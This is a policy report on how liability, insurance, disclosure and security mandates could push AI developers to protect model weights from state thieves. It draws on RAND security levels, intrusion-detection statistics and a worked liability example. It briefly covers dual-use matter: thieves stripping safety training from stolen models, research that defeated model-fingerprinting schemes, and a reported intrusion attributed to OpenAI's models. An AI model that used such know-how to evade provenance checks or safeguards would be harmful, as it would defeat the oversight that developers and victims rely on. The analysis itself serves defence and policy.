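# Liability, insurance and disclosure as alternatives to prescriptive security mandates for AI developers

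## Model weights, state attackers and the four kinds of rule

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, hold files that foreign intelligence services have reason to steal. A government that wants developers to protect those files can impose a security mandate, which is a legal duty to adopt stated measures or reach a stated level of protection before anything goes wrong. It can also let the developer choose the measures and give it an incentive to choose well. Liability makes the developer pay for harm that follows a theft. Compulsory insurance makes it pay a premium in advance. Disclosure obliges it to tell others how it protects its files and when that protection has failed. State attackers, meaning a government's intelligence or military hackers or a group working for them, are the hardest test for any of these rules.

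### What a thief gains from one copy

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, singled them out for protection because they are the product of all the expensive computing power, data and research that go into building a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a finished model is far cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens according to RAND (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, which the thief may be able to infer from the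 weights.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, because the developer cannot recall it or switch it off and the thief can duplicate it at will. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. SecurityWeek pointed out that a developer may not know its weights have been stolen, because the original file stays where it was.

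A thief who runs a stolen model on their own machines escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also watch for customers who make such requests. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting weights, noted in a talk (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*) that a thief can strip out the safety training. The developer also can't monitor the thief's requests, because they don't pass through its servers.

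Stealing a model also saves a state the time needed to research and train it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the theft of weights from the theft of insights, the techniques for building models. Stolen weights give immediate capability with no further research, while stolen insights help with every later generation and could give a rival years of progress. Weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a state that steals one model may also learn part of how to build the next.

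The size of frontier weights gives defenders one advantage. The weights fill terabytes, so a developer can slow theft by capping the speed at which data leaves the machines that hold them. A two-terabyte file, for example, would take about four and a half hours to copy out over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about six months if the hardware limited the connection to one megabit per second.

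### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights. It then sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a matching security level for each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both scales unchanged in 2026.

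| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such attempts |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
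| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations |

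State attackers belong in the bottom two rows. The most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a developer's exposure to an OC5 operation depends on how much a state wants its model. The experts thought eight of the 38 attack methods were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company could block everything criminals are likely to try and still be vulnerable to those eight.

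SL5 is worded more weakly than the levels below it. A developer could fully meet the SL5 benchmark and still lose its weights, which matters for any rule that makes payment depend on the outcome.

At SL3, a developer keeps its weights on dedicated devices in centrally managed storage. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive access needs approval from more than one person. The company runs a programme to catch disloyal insiders, hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and maintains two independent layers of security. These measures are demanding but recognisable as corporate security.

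For SL5, RAND asks for the equivalent of US rules for Top Secret compartmented information. Weights that are not in production use stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody enters unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the developer or from an extremely reliable source, and engineers may not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault. There are eight independent layers of security.

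Thiergart's task force has begun to turn this into specifications. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), places machines with direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave sits inside a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, so one drawback of SL5 is slower research.

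Legislators who require SL5 would be taking a side in a dispute among experts about whether it is worthwhile. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### The time, money and government help that SL5 needs

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It suggested that the critical measures might take around five years to develop and deploy, and expected developers to need help from the national security community. It was unsure whether the work would happen unless somebody asked for it.

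Part of that assessment has since changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models and concludes that they could be built today with proven technologies. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also urges detailed design and prototyping, so its conclusion rests on engineering analysis rather than a working building. Such a facility would do little for a developer that wants to train its next model or serve the public over the internet.

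The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues argue that this requires starting now, because secure buildings take years and chipmakers settle the security features of a new chip years before they sell it. A rule that changes a developer's spending only after a theft is discovered would act too late to meet that schedule.

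Spending more money may not be enough to reach SL5 either. The draft standard leaves open whether private staff vetting can ever be sufficient, or whether companies would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Fear of a lawsuit can make a developer willing to pay for deeper background checks, but it cannot give the developer an intelligence agency's authority to carry them out.

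In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), members of the RAND team estimate that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own the facilities, and their builders would draw on several agencies. The estimate is a single line in a pitch for public funding and gives an order of magnitude at best.

### Where developers stand

There is little evidence on how well developers protect their weights today. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that developers' security levels were not stated publicly anywhere. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She knows the companies well, but her estimate was informal and is now more than a year old.

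Later work supports this view without giving levels. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts and concluded that developers face state threats beyond what any single company can handle. Several of its authors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, judged that AI data centres are "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats" and added that security features are cheaper to build in at the outset. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, issued *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026 as a first public draft, with a gap analysis and basic recommendations.

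In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The plans vary, and most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

### Four kinds of rule

The four rules differ in when they take effect and in who decides how much security is enough.

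| Rule | When it takes effect | Who decides what is enough | What a developer risks by falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mandate | Before harm | The regulator | Fines or orders, even if no theft occurs |
| Liability | After harm | A court | Damages owed to the people harmed |
| Insurance | Before harm, when the insurer sets its terms | The insurer | A higher premium, or no cover |
| Disclosure | When the developer publishes its practices or reports a breach | Readers: customers, investors, officials, the press | Lost business and closer scrutiny |

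A mandate needs an institution to administer it. RAND studied compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four elements they depend on: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. For AI, the security requirements are already a difficulty, because RAND describes its 2024 benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A regulator would have to finish them and keep revising them as attackers improve.

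Liability comes in two main forms. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper is liable if a customer slips on a spill left on the floor all morning, but probably not if the shopkeeper mopped it up promptly and put out a sign. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the person took reasonable care. A tiger's owner is liable if it bites someone, however strong the cage was. Under negligence, whether a developer owes damages depends on what security a court considers reasonable against a foreign intelligence service. Under strict liability, the court does not need to decide what was reasonable, and the developer has to work out for itself whether another layer of security would cost less than the damages it would avoid.

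Insurance moves the judgement to an insurer, which loses money when it judges badly. The insurer can inspect a developer, charge it more for weak defences, or refuse to cover it. The danger is moral hazard, meaning that a developer may take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer and by making cover conditional on precautions. Without such terms, requiring developers to insure could leave model weights less secure than before.

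Disclosure rules do not set a required level of security. They work only if readers understand what they are told and have a reason to act on it. A business customer might leave a developer that cannot keep its customers' data safe, but has much less reason to leave one whose model a foreign state might copy and use against somebody else.

### What a developer already has reason to protect

Developers would spend money on security even without a rule. Model weights are very valuable because competitors do not have them, and a developer would lose revenue if a criminal sold them or a rival used them to offer the same service at a lower price. IFP accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. Those incentives are enough to explain much of the security at SL2 and SL3.

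A developer's commercial incentive to protect its model weights weakens when the attacker is a state. An intelligence service that secretly uses a stolen model to break into hospitals or power companies in another country may not take any customers from the developer. The losses fall on the hospitals, the power companies and the people who rely on them. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the developer does not bear it unless a rule requires it to. IFP adds that competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that alone accepts the expense and delay of very high security falls behind its competitors. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

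A developer's own interest therefore justifies security up to roughly the level on RAND's scale that stops criminals, but not the higher levels needed to stop states. The size of this shortfall depends on the sums at stake and on the chance that anyone discovers the theft. A lawmaker needs to know which of the four rules, alone or together, would make a developer that already pays to stop criminals pay to stop states as well.

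## Would a theft by a state be noticed and traced?

Liability, insurance payouts and any duty to report a theft depend on somebody finding out what happened to the weights. That takes four steps, and the rules rely on some more than others.

| Step | What somebody must establish | Which rules rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | That someone copied the weights | Duties to report a theft; insurance claims; liability |
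| Attribution | Who copied them | Insurance clauses that exclude state attacks; arguments in court over what care could have stopped the thief |
| Linking harm | That a later harm came from the stolen model | Liability, and insurance against liability |
| Public proof | The link, with evidence that a court can examine | Liability; disputed insurance claims |

The steps can happen in a different order. For example, an unusual attack on a power company might be the first sign that a model has been stolen. A regulator that enforces a security mandate by inspection doesn't need any of these steps, because an inspector can find a missing safeguard before a theft happens.

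### The public record of weight thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but cautioned that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND counted became known because somebody posted the files online, which an intelligence service would have good reason to avoid.

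One later case comes close. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other businesses. They used the company's internal credentials the first time and a breach at an outside cloud provider the second. The company's first notice reported no access to customers' models or datasets. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reported that Fireworks confirmed in November that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, so this is not the kind of theft that worries governments.

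According to the Russian business outlet Инк, Fireworks says it noticed the second intrusion on the day it happened, but it did not establish until November that weights were among the things exposed. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly identified the attackers by then. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, the company believes they wanted money, perhaps from reselling access to models.

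There is no confirmed case of a state stealing a model from a frontier developer. Perhaps no state has done so, or perhaps one has and the developer either didn't notice or didn't disclose it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public.

Suppose states had stolen weights three times, and each theft independently had a one-in-five chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, compared with 100% if no thefts had happened. A lack of reports would be only about twice as likely without the thefts as with them, so it would be weak evidence that none had happened. If each theft had a nine-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of the three would be one in a thousand, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real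 chance. A lawmaker therefore can't use the lack of reported thefts to estimate how often thefts go unseen without first assuming the answer.

### State intrusions in other industries

Other industries have a longer record of state intrusions. Investigators have examined three of them in particular detail.

| Intrusion | Time inside before discovery | Who noticed | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
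| SolarWinds (2019–2020) | About 15 months in the company's own network | FireEye, a security company that used SolarWinds software | The US formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service four months after discovery |
| Microsoft Exchange Online (2023) | About a month | The US State Department, a customer | Microsoft named a China-based group within a month |
| Salt Typhoon (public since 2024) | Probably one to two years, by US officials' estimate | In part US government security staff, who had seen the same group in federal networks | US agencies blamed China about a month after the first press reports |

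SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers slipped malicious code into an update that went to about 18,000 customers, including several US government agencies. FireEye found the code in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. Until then, neither SolarWinds nor the agencies had reported the breach.

The Exchange Online case is the closest parallel to stolen weights. Hackers obtained a signing key, a secret file that Microsoft's systems use to confirm users' identities, and used it to read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed because it paid for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. Copying a key, like copying model weights, leaves the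 original in place. Microsoft learned of the theft only because the hackers used the key on Microsoft's own service, where a customer could see the effects. If a state ran a stolen model on its own machines, nobody outside would be able to notice the theft in this way.

The Salt Typhoon hackers entered the networks of large US telephone companies and accessed call records and some private communications. The companies did not discover the intrusion quickly, even though they run critical infrastructure and employ substantial security teams.

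Attribution came faster than detection in these cases. Microsoft and the US government already tracked the groups involved and could compare their methods with earlier attacks. Russia and China denied responsibility, and no court had to test the evidence against either. Sometimes attribution depends on the responsible party admitting its role. Intruders broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relays a claim that OpenAI needed ten days to tell the company that OpenAI's own models were responsible.

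### How long intruders go unnoticed

Three famous cases may not be typical. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%, often to demand a ransom. A spy who wants to keep using a stolen model has no reason to demand one. Among victims who weren't told by the attacker, about 40% learned of the intrusion from someone outside the company.

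The longest intrusions in the data lasted 393 days on average and involved BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point that hackers install on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run. Many companies keep logs of activity on their systems for only 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that these companies cannot tell how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion reached. Some intruders also delete logs as they go. A developer might therefore know that a foreign service had been inside its network but not whether the weights had been taken. A rule that takes effect on "theft" needs to specify what happens when the developer can't tell whether a theft occurred.

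A cap on copying speed gives the developer more time to discover a theft before it is complete. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 185 days to copy. If a spy started copying on the first day and the developer discovered the intrusion after 122 days, the median for espionage, the spy would still lack about a third of the file. If discovery took 393 days, the spy would have finished months earlier. Both results assume that the limit works and that the spy cannot get round it. They suggest that a developer can improve its odds by slowing the copying and by finding intrusions sooner.

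Mandiant's figures cannot be used to estimate what share of intrusions are discovered, because they include only the discovered ones. If companies discovered 40 of 100 state intrusions, after a median of 122 days, the published figure would be 122 days, even though nobody had found the other 60. The figures therefore understate how long intruders stay hidden, by an unknown amount. They also cover only organisations that called in Mandiant.

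This also makes changes from year to year hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to more long espionage cases and more cases of North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. Such a rise could mean that spies are hiding better, or that defenders have become better at finding spies who had already been hiding.

### The Google engineer who took AI secrets

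In the best-documented theft from an AI company, an employee took chip and software designs, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, worked on software for the company's AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

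Google took ordinary precautions. The indictment describes restricted access to sensitive files, logs of certain data transfers, and automated checks for suspicious logins. Google noticed a problem only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he was not planning to leave and signed an affidavit saying he had deleted the material. The investigator then closed the case, as The Wire China reported from the trial.

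Three weeks later Google received a tip that Ding had been in Beijing, pitching his own company to investors. Investigators searched his network history only after the tip gave them a reason to, and found records of the earlier uploads, the first made 19 months before. They also saw on camera footage that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He saw no evidence that Ding's colleagues in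 China had government ties or that Ding meant to hand secrets to an official, according to the extract in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions, which don't require proving a case to a jury, on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

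The case gives mixed results on the four steps. The theft was detected only after 19 months, and only with the help of a tip. Identifying the thief was easy because he had used his work laptop and a personal cloud account. Nobody showed harm to third parties, and The Wire China noted that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. The jury accepted the proof of theft, but the link to a state failed in court.

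Ding was also unusually easy to catch. He advertised his experience with Google's technology on stage, and he was in California when the FBI searched his home. An intelligence officer who stole weights from abroad would not advertise such experience or have a home the FBI could search.

Prosecutors can fail to prove a case against a state-owned company even after many years. In July 2026, US prosecutors dropped an economic espionage case that they had begun in 2011 against the Chinese company Pangang Group. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the criminal courts as often the hardest and most resource-intensive place to get a result. A person suing a developer would only have to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than in a criminal case. But they could not obtain a search warrant, and the developer or a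 foreign government would hold most of the evidence.

### Recognising a stolen model in use

Suppose a state steals a model and uses it to write malicious code for an attack on a power company. The company's investigators may recover the code, trace some of the attackers' servers, and even work out which country was responsible. But they still might not learn which model wrote the code, or whether a model wrote it at all.

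A state that stole a model could keep it on private machines, where no outsider could send it questions. It could also retrain the model, which would change the weights and how the model answers. If accused, the state could deny having the model or claim to have built something similar itself. Investigators would also have to rule out that the state was using a freely downloadable model, or the developer's paid service under a false name.

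Fingerprinting methods can identify a copied model, and the most reliable ones compare its weights with those of the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that training starts from random numbers, so two models that started separately should resemble each other no more than chance allows, whatever data their developers used. Its tests covered all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly picked out every pair with a shared origin. They still worked after extensive further training, and a second version withstood deliberate attempts to disguise a copy. The tests would provide strong evidence if an investigator had the suspect's weights, but a foreign intelligence service will not hand them over.

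Other methods require only the ability to send prompts to the suspect model. Before release, the developer trains its model to answer a secret prompt in an odd way, such as with a meaningless phrase. If somebody else's service gives the same answer, the developer has grounds to claim the model as its own. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) took the role of a dishonest operator trying to hide a model's origin, and defeated all ten recent schemes they tested while keeping the model useful. Even a scheme that withstood such attacks would help only against a thief who let outsiders send prompts to the model, such as a company selling access to it.

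Methods that need only text would suit an investigator better, because an attack may leave text behind. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the tendency of models to memorize more of the training data from late in training. A developer that knows the order of its training data can check whether a text reflects that order. One version of the test could work with a few hundred words or so, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times. A version without retraining needed several hundred thousand words. The experiments used open models and ordinary generated text, so they are only a starting point for identifying which model wrote a short piece of malicious code.

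Fingerprinting can at best show which model somebody used, not how they got it, because a paying customer's output comes from the same weights as a thief's. A rival can also train its own model on answers bought from the developer, which is called distillation. The rival's model may then give answers similar to the original's even though nobody copied any weights. Mandiant reports that attackers already use distillation.

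The link might come instead from a defector, an intercepted message or a seized computer. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft could warn the developer privately but might refuse to testify, because doing so could expose its source. Victims of an attack could then have no evidence to use in court, even if officials were confident that a stolen model had contributed to it.

### What ranges the evidence supports

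Nobody has the data for a defensible probability at any of the four steps.

| Step | Range for cases that came to light | Probability for a state theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From about a month to two years | None available |
| Attribution | From under a month to about four months after discovery or first press reports | None available |
| Linking harm | No public case | None available |
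| Public proof | No public case for weights; in Ding's case, theft proved and the state link rejected | None available |

The ranges in the middle column come from a handful of intrusions, all of which were detected. A developer that slows outgoing traffic, keeps its logs for years and searches them regularly should do better than those victims, but one facing a state's top-priority operation could do much worse.

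A person suing over harm done with stolen weights would need the theft to be detected, linked to the harm and proven publicly. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, one theft in eight would lead to a provable claim, and the damages a developer could expect to pay would shrink in the same proportion. A 50% chance is generous for the link, because no investigator has yet publicly traced an attack to a stolen model.

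There is no measured value for the detection probability, so a lawmaker has to assume one. A sensible check is to test a proposed rule at several values, perhaps 5%, 20% and 50%, and see whether it would still make a developer pay for better defences at the lowest.

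## Calculating how much of the loss the developer would bear

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm to other people only to the extent that the developer expects to pay damages for it.

### A worked example

Acme is an invented developer, and all its figures are illustrative. It already has security that stops criminals, and it is considering spending $1 billion more a year on defences against states. The defences would cut the yearly chance that a state steals its weights from 10% to 2%. A theft would do $100 billion of harm to other people and cost Acme $2 billion in lost business. Acme has $50 billion available to pay damages.

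The chance that anyone would detect a theft is 30%. If someone did, the chance that victims could prove in court that the stolen model had harmed them would be 20%. Acme would therefore pay damages after 6% of thefts (0.3 × 0.2). For simplicity, this assumes strict liability, under which Acme owes damages however careful it was.

| What the new defences save or cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
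| Harm to other people | 8% × $100 billion | $8 billion saved |
| Acme's own lost business | 8% × $2 billion | $0.16 billion saved |
| Damages Acme would pay | 8% × 6% × $50 billion | $0.24 billion saved |
| Price of the defences | | $1 billion spent |

The defences would cost Acme $1 billion and benefit society by $8 billion a year. Liability more than doubles what Acme itself would save by buying them, from $0.16 billion to $0.40 billion, but that is still less than they cost, so Acme does not buy them.

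If a theft does $100 billion of harm and Acme would pay after only 6% of thefts, its expected bill is $6 billion per theft. Acme has only $50 billion, so it could pay at most half the damages, which lowers the expected bill to $3 billion. Acme therefore behaves as if a theft would do $3 billion of harm to other people.

### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984) sets out the standard comparison of liability and regulation. It identifies four factors that determine which works better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

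A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns ability to pay and escape from suit into a formula. A company that spends *x* on care has a probability *p(x)* of causing an accident. It chooses *x* to make this sum as small as possible:

*x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}*

Here *q* is the chance of a suit after an accident, *h* is the harm, *y* is the company's assets, and "min" means the smaller of the two. The best choice for society minimises *x + p(x) × h*. The two sums match only if a suit is certain and the company can pay in full.

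For Acme, *q* has to account for the chances of detection and proof as well as the chance of a suit, so it is 6%. Shavell's formula leaves out the company's own losses, which are $2 billion per theft. With those added, Acme's expected annual loss is $0.5 billion if it does nothing and $1.1 billion if it buys the defences, including their price.

**Ability to pay.** A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. If the harm from a theft rose from $50 billion to $500 billion, the damages Acme expects to pay would stay the same, so liability gives it no extra incentive to prevent the worst thefts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) adds the problem of "charity hazard", in which a company takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it.

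The judgment-proof problem is somewhat milder under negligence. If a court accepted the $1 billion defences as reasonable care, Acme could avoid all damages by buying them, even if a theft happened. It would then save $0.30 billion in expected damages instead of $0.24 billion, which would raise its total saving to $0.46 billion, still less than half the price of the defences.

**Escape from suit.** Shavell notes that victims of health and environmental harms may never sue, because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread across many people. Harm from stolen weights can have both features. It may also be harder to trace than pollution from a factory, because the thief has a reason to hide the theft and investigators may have no site to inspect.

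In Shavell's model, a regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard that is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability avoids this because each company chooses its own precautions using what it knows. Acme does know its own network, and how much money and time each safeguard would take, better than an official could.

But an intelligence agency may know much more than Acme does about which states want Acme's weights and how they would try to steal them. Shavell extends his model to cover a regulator with information that companies lack. If companies underestimate the risk, they take even less care than their low expected damages would lead them to take. If Acme wrongly believed that the defences would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1%, it would expect to save only $0.20 billion a year.

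A single standard does less damage if the companies it covers are alike. Shavell finds that regulation works better than liability if companies differ little in the harm they might do. There are few frontier developers, and a regulator could also study each one, a possibility his model excludes.

The administrative costs of liability are legal services, the litigants' time and the running of the courts, according to Shavell's survey of accident law. These costs arise only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. That would favour liability if there were thousands of companies to inspect and accidents were rare and simple. But there are only a handful of developers, so inspection is relatively cheap, and a single lawsuit over stolen weights could involve thousands of claimants and secret intelligence.

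Acme's limited assets and good chance of escaping suit are therefore strong reasons not to rely on liability alone. The developer's better knowledge of its own systems is the main reason to keep some liability. Shavell similarly thinks the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

In his model, it is often best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if the chance of being sued is low enough, or companies' assets are small enough, no company exceeds the standard and liability adds nothing. This probably applies to Acme, which treats $100 billion of harm as $3 billion.

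### Multiplying the damages

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer is held liable. A company held liable for one spill in four should pay four times the harm from that spill, so that on average it pays for all the harm it causes.

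Acme pays after 6% of thefts, so the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.06, or about 17. For a theft that does $100 billion of harm, a court would have to award about $1.7 trillion. Acme would go bankrupt and pay $50 billion, the same as it would have paid without the multiplier. The defences would still save it an expected $0.24 billion in damages, and it still would not buy them.

The multiplier works in full only when Acme can pay the multiplied sum, which it can for thefts that do up to $3 billion of harm. It would work well for a leak of customer records, for instance. But if thefts of weights did only $3 billion of harm, the defences would not be worth $1 billion a year to society.

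If Acme were richer, with $175 billion to lose, and a court could take all of it, expected damages would be just high enough to make the defences worth buying. What the owners stand to lose includes the value of the business as well as its cash, but the business might already be worth less by the time a court ruled.

The multiplier also depends on the chance of detection, which is unknown, so a court would have to pick a figure. With the chance of proof still at 20%, the multiplier would be 10 if half of all thefts were detected, 25 if a fifth were, and 100 if one in twenty were.

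Existing US law would also be an obstacle. Calandrillo (2012) criticises the Supreme Court for capping punitive damages at about ten times ordinary damages, which he says makes no economic sense. He also objects that courts require egregious behaviour before awarding punitive damages. Acme might only have declined an expensive safeguard that its competitors had also declined, which a court might not consider egregious.

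A tax on risk would not depend on catching anybody. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that the law should use liability fully and add a tax to make up for injurers who escape suit. Suppose the government charged Acme each year for the $97 billion of harm per theft that it would otherwise not pay for, multiplied by the chance of a theft that year. The charge would be $9.7 billion a year without the new defences and about $1.9 billion with them, so Acme would buy them at once. Officials would first have to estimate the chance of theft with and without the defences, which requires much the same information as writing a security mandate. Shavell objects that taxes leave out some of the things that affect expected harm.

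### When the answer changes

The probabilities are guesses, so the table shows how far they would have to move to change Acme's decision. It gives Acme's total yearly saving, in billions of dollars, with everything else unchanged. Acme buys the defences if the saving reaches 1.00.

| Chance of detection | 20% chance of proof after detection | 50% chance of proof | 80% chance of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
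| 5% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.76 | **1.12** |
| 50% | 0.56 | **1.16** | **1.76** |
| 100% | 0.96 | **2.16** | **3.36** |

Acme needs to expect to pay after at least 21% of thefts, up from 6% at the start, and reaching that level requires improving both detection and proof. If only 5% or 20% of thefts are detected, no change in the rules of evidence is enough, because Acme would pay too rarely even if proof were certain. If every theft is detected but victims can prove harm only one time in five, Acme would pay after 20% of thefts, which is still just short.

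Giving Acme unlimited money would not be enough either. The reduction in its expected damages would then be $0.48 billion a year, for a total saving of $0.64 billion. Compulsory insurance covering the full $100 billion could do no better at the same 6% chance of paying, even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly.

Other changes would make Acme spend without any improvement in detection or proof:

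- The defences cost $0.4 billion a year or less, perhaps because the government pays for the rest.
- A theft costs Acme $9.5 billion or more in lost business, instead of $2 billion.
- The defences cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points, for example from 25% to 5%.

Acme would be right not to buy the defences if a theft did less than $10.5 billion of harm to other people, because they would then cost society more than they saved. The case for forcing Acme to buy them therefore depends on a theft doing more harm than that, and nobody has measured the harm. The $100 billion figure is far above the threshold, but it is an assumption.

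### Spending that works only as a whole

Acme's choice so far has been all or nothing, but companies usually set a security budget by asking what each additional dollar buys. The best-known model of that decision comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company holds information with a vulnerability *v*, the chance that an attack would succeed without further spending. *L* is the chance of an attack multiplied by the money the company would lose in a breach. If the company spends *z*, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to *S(z, v)*, and the company's net gain is:

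*[v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

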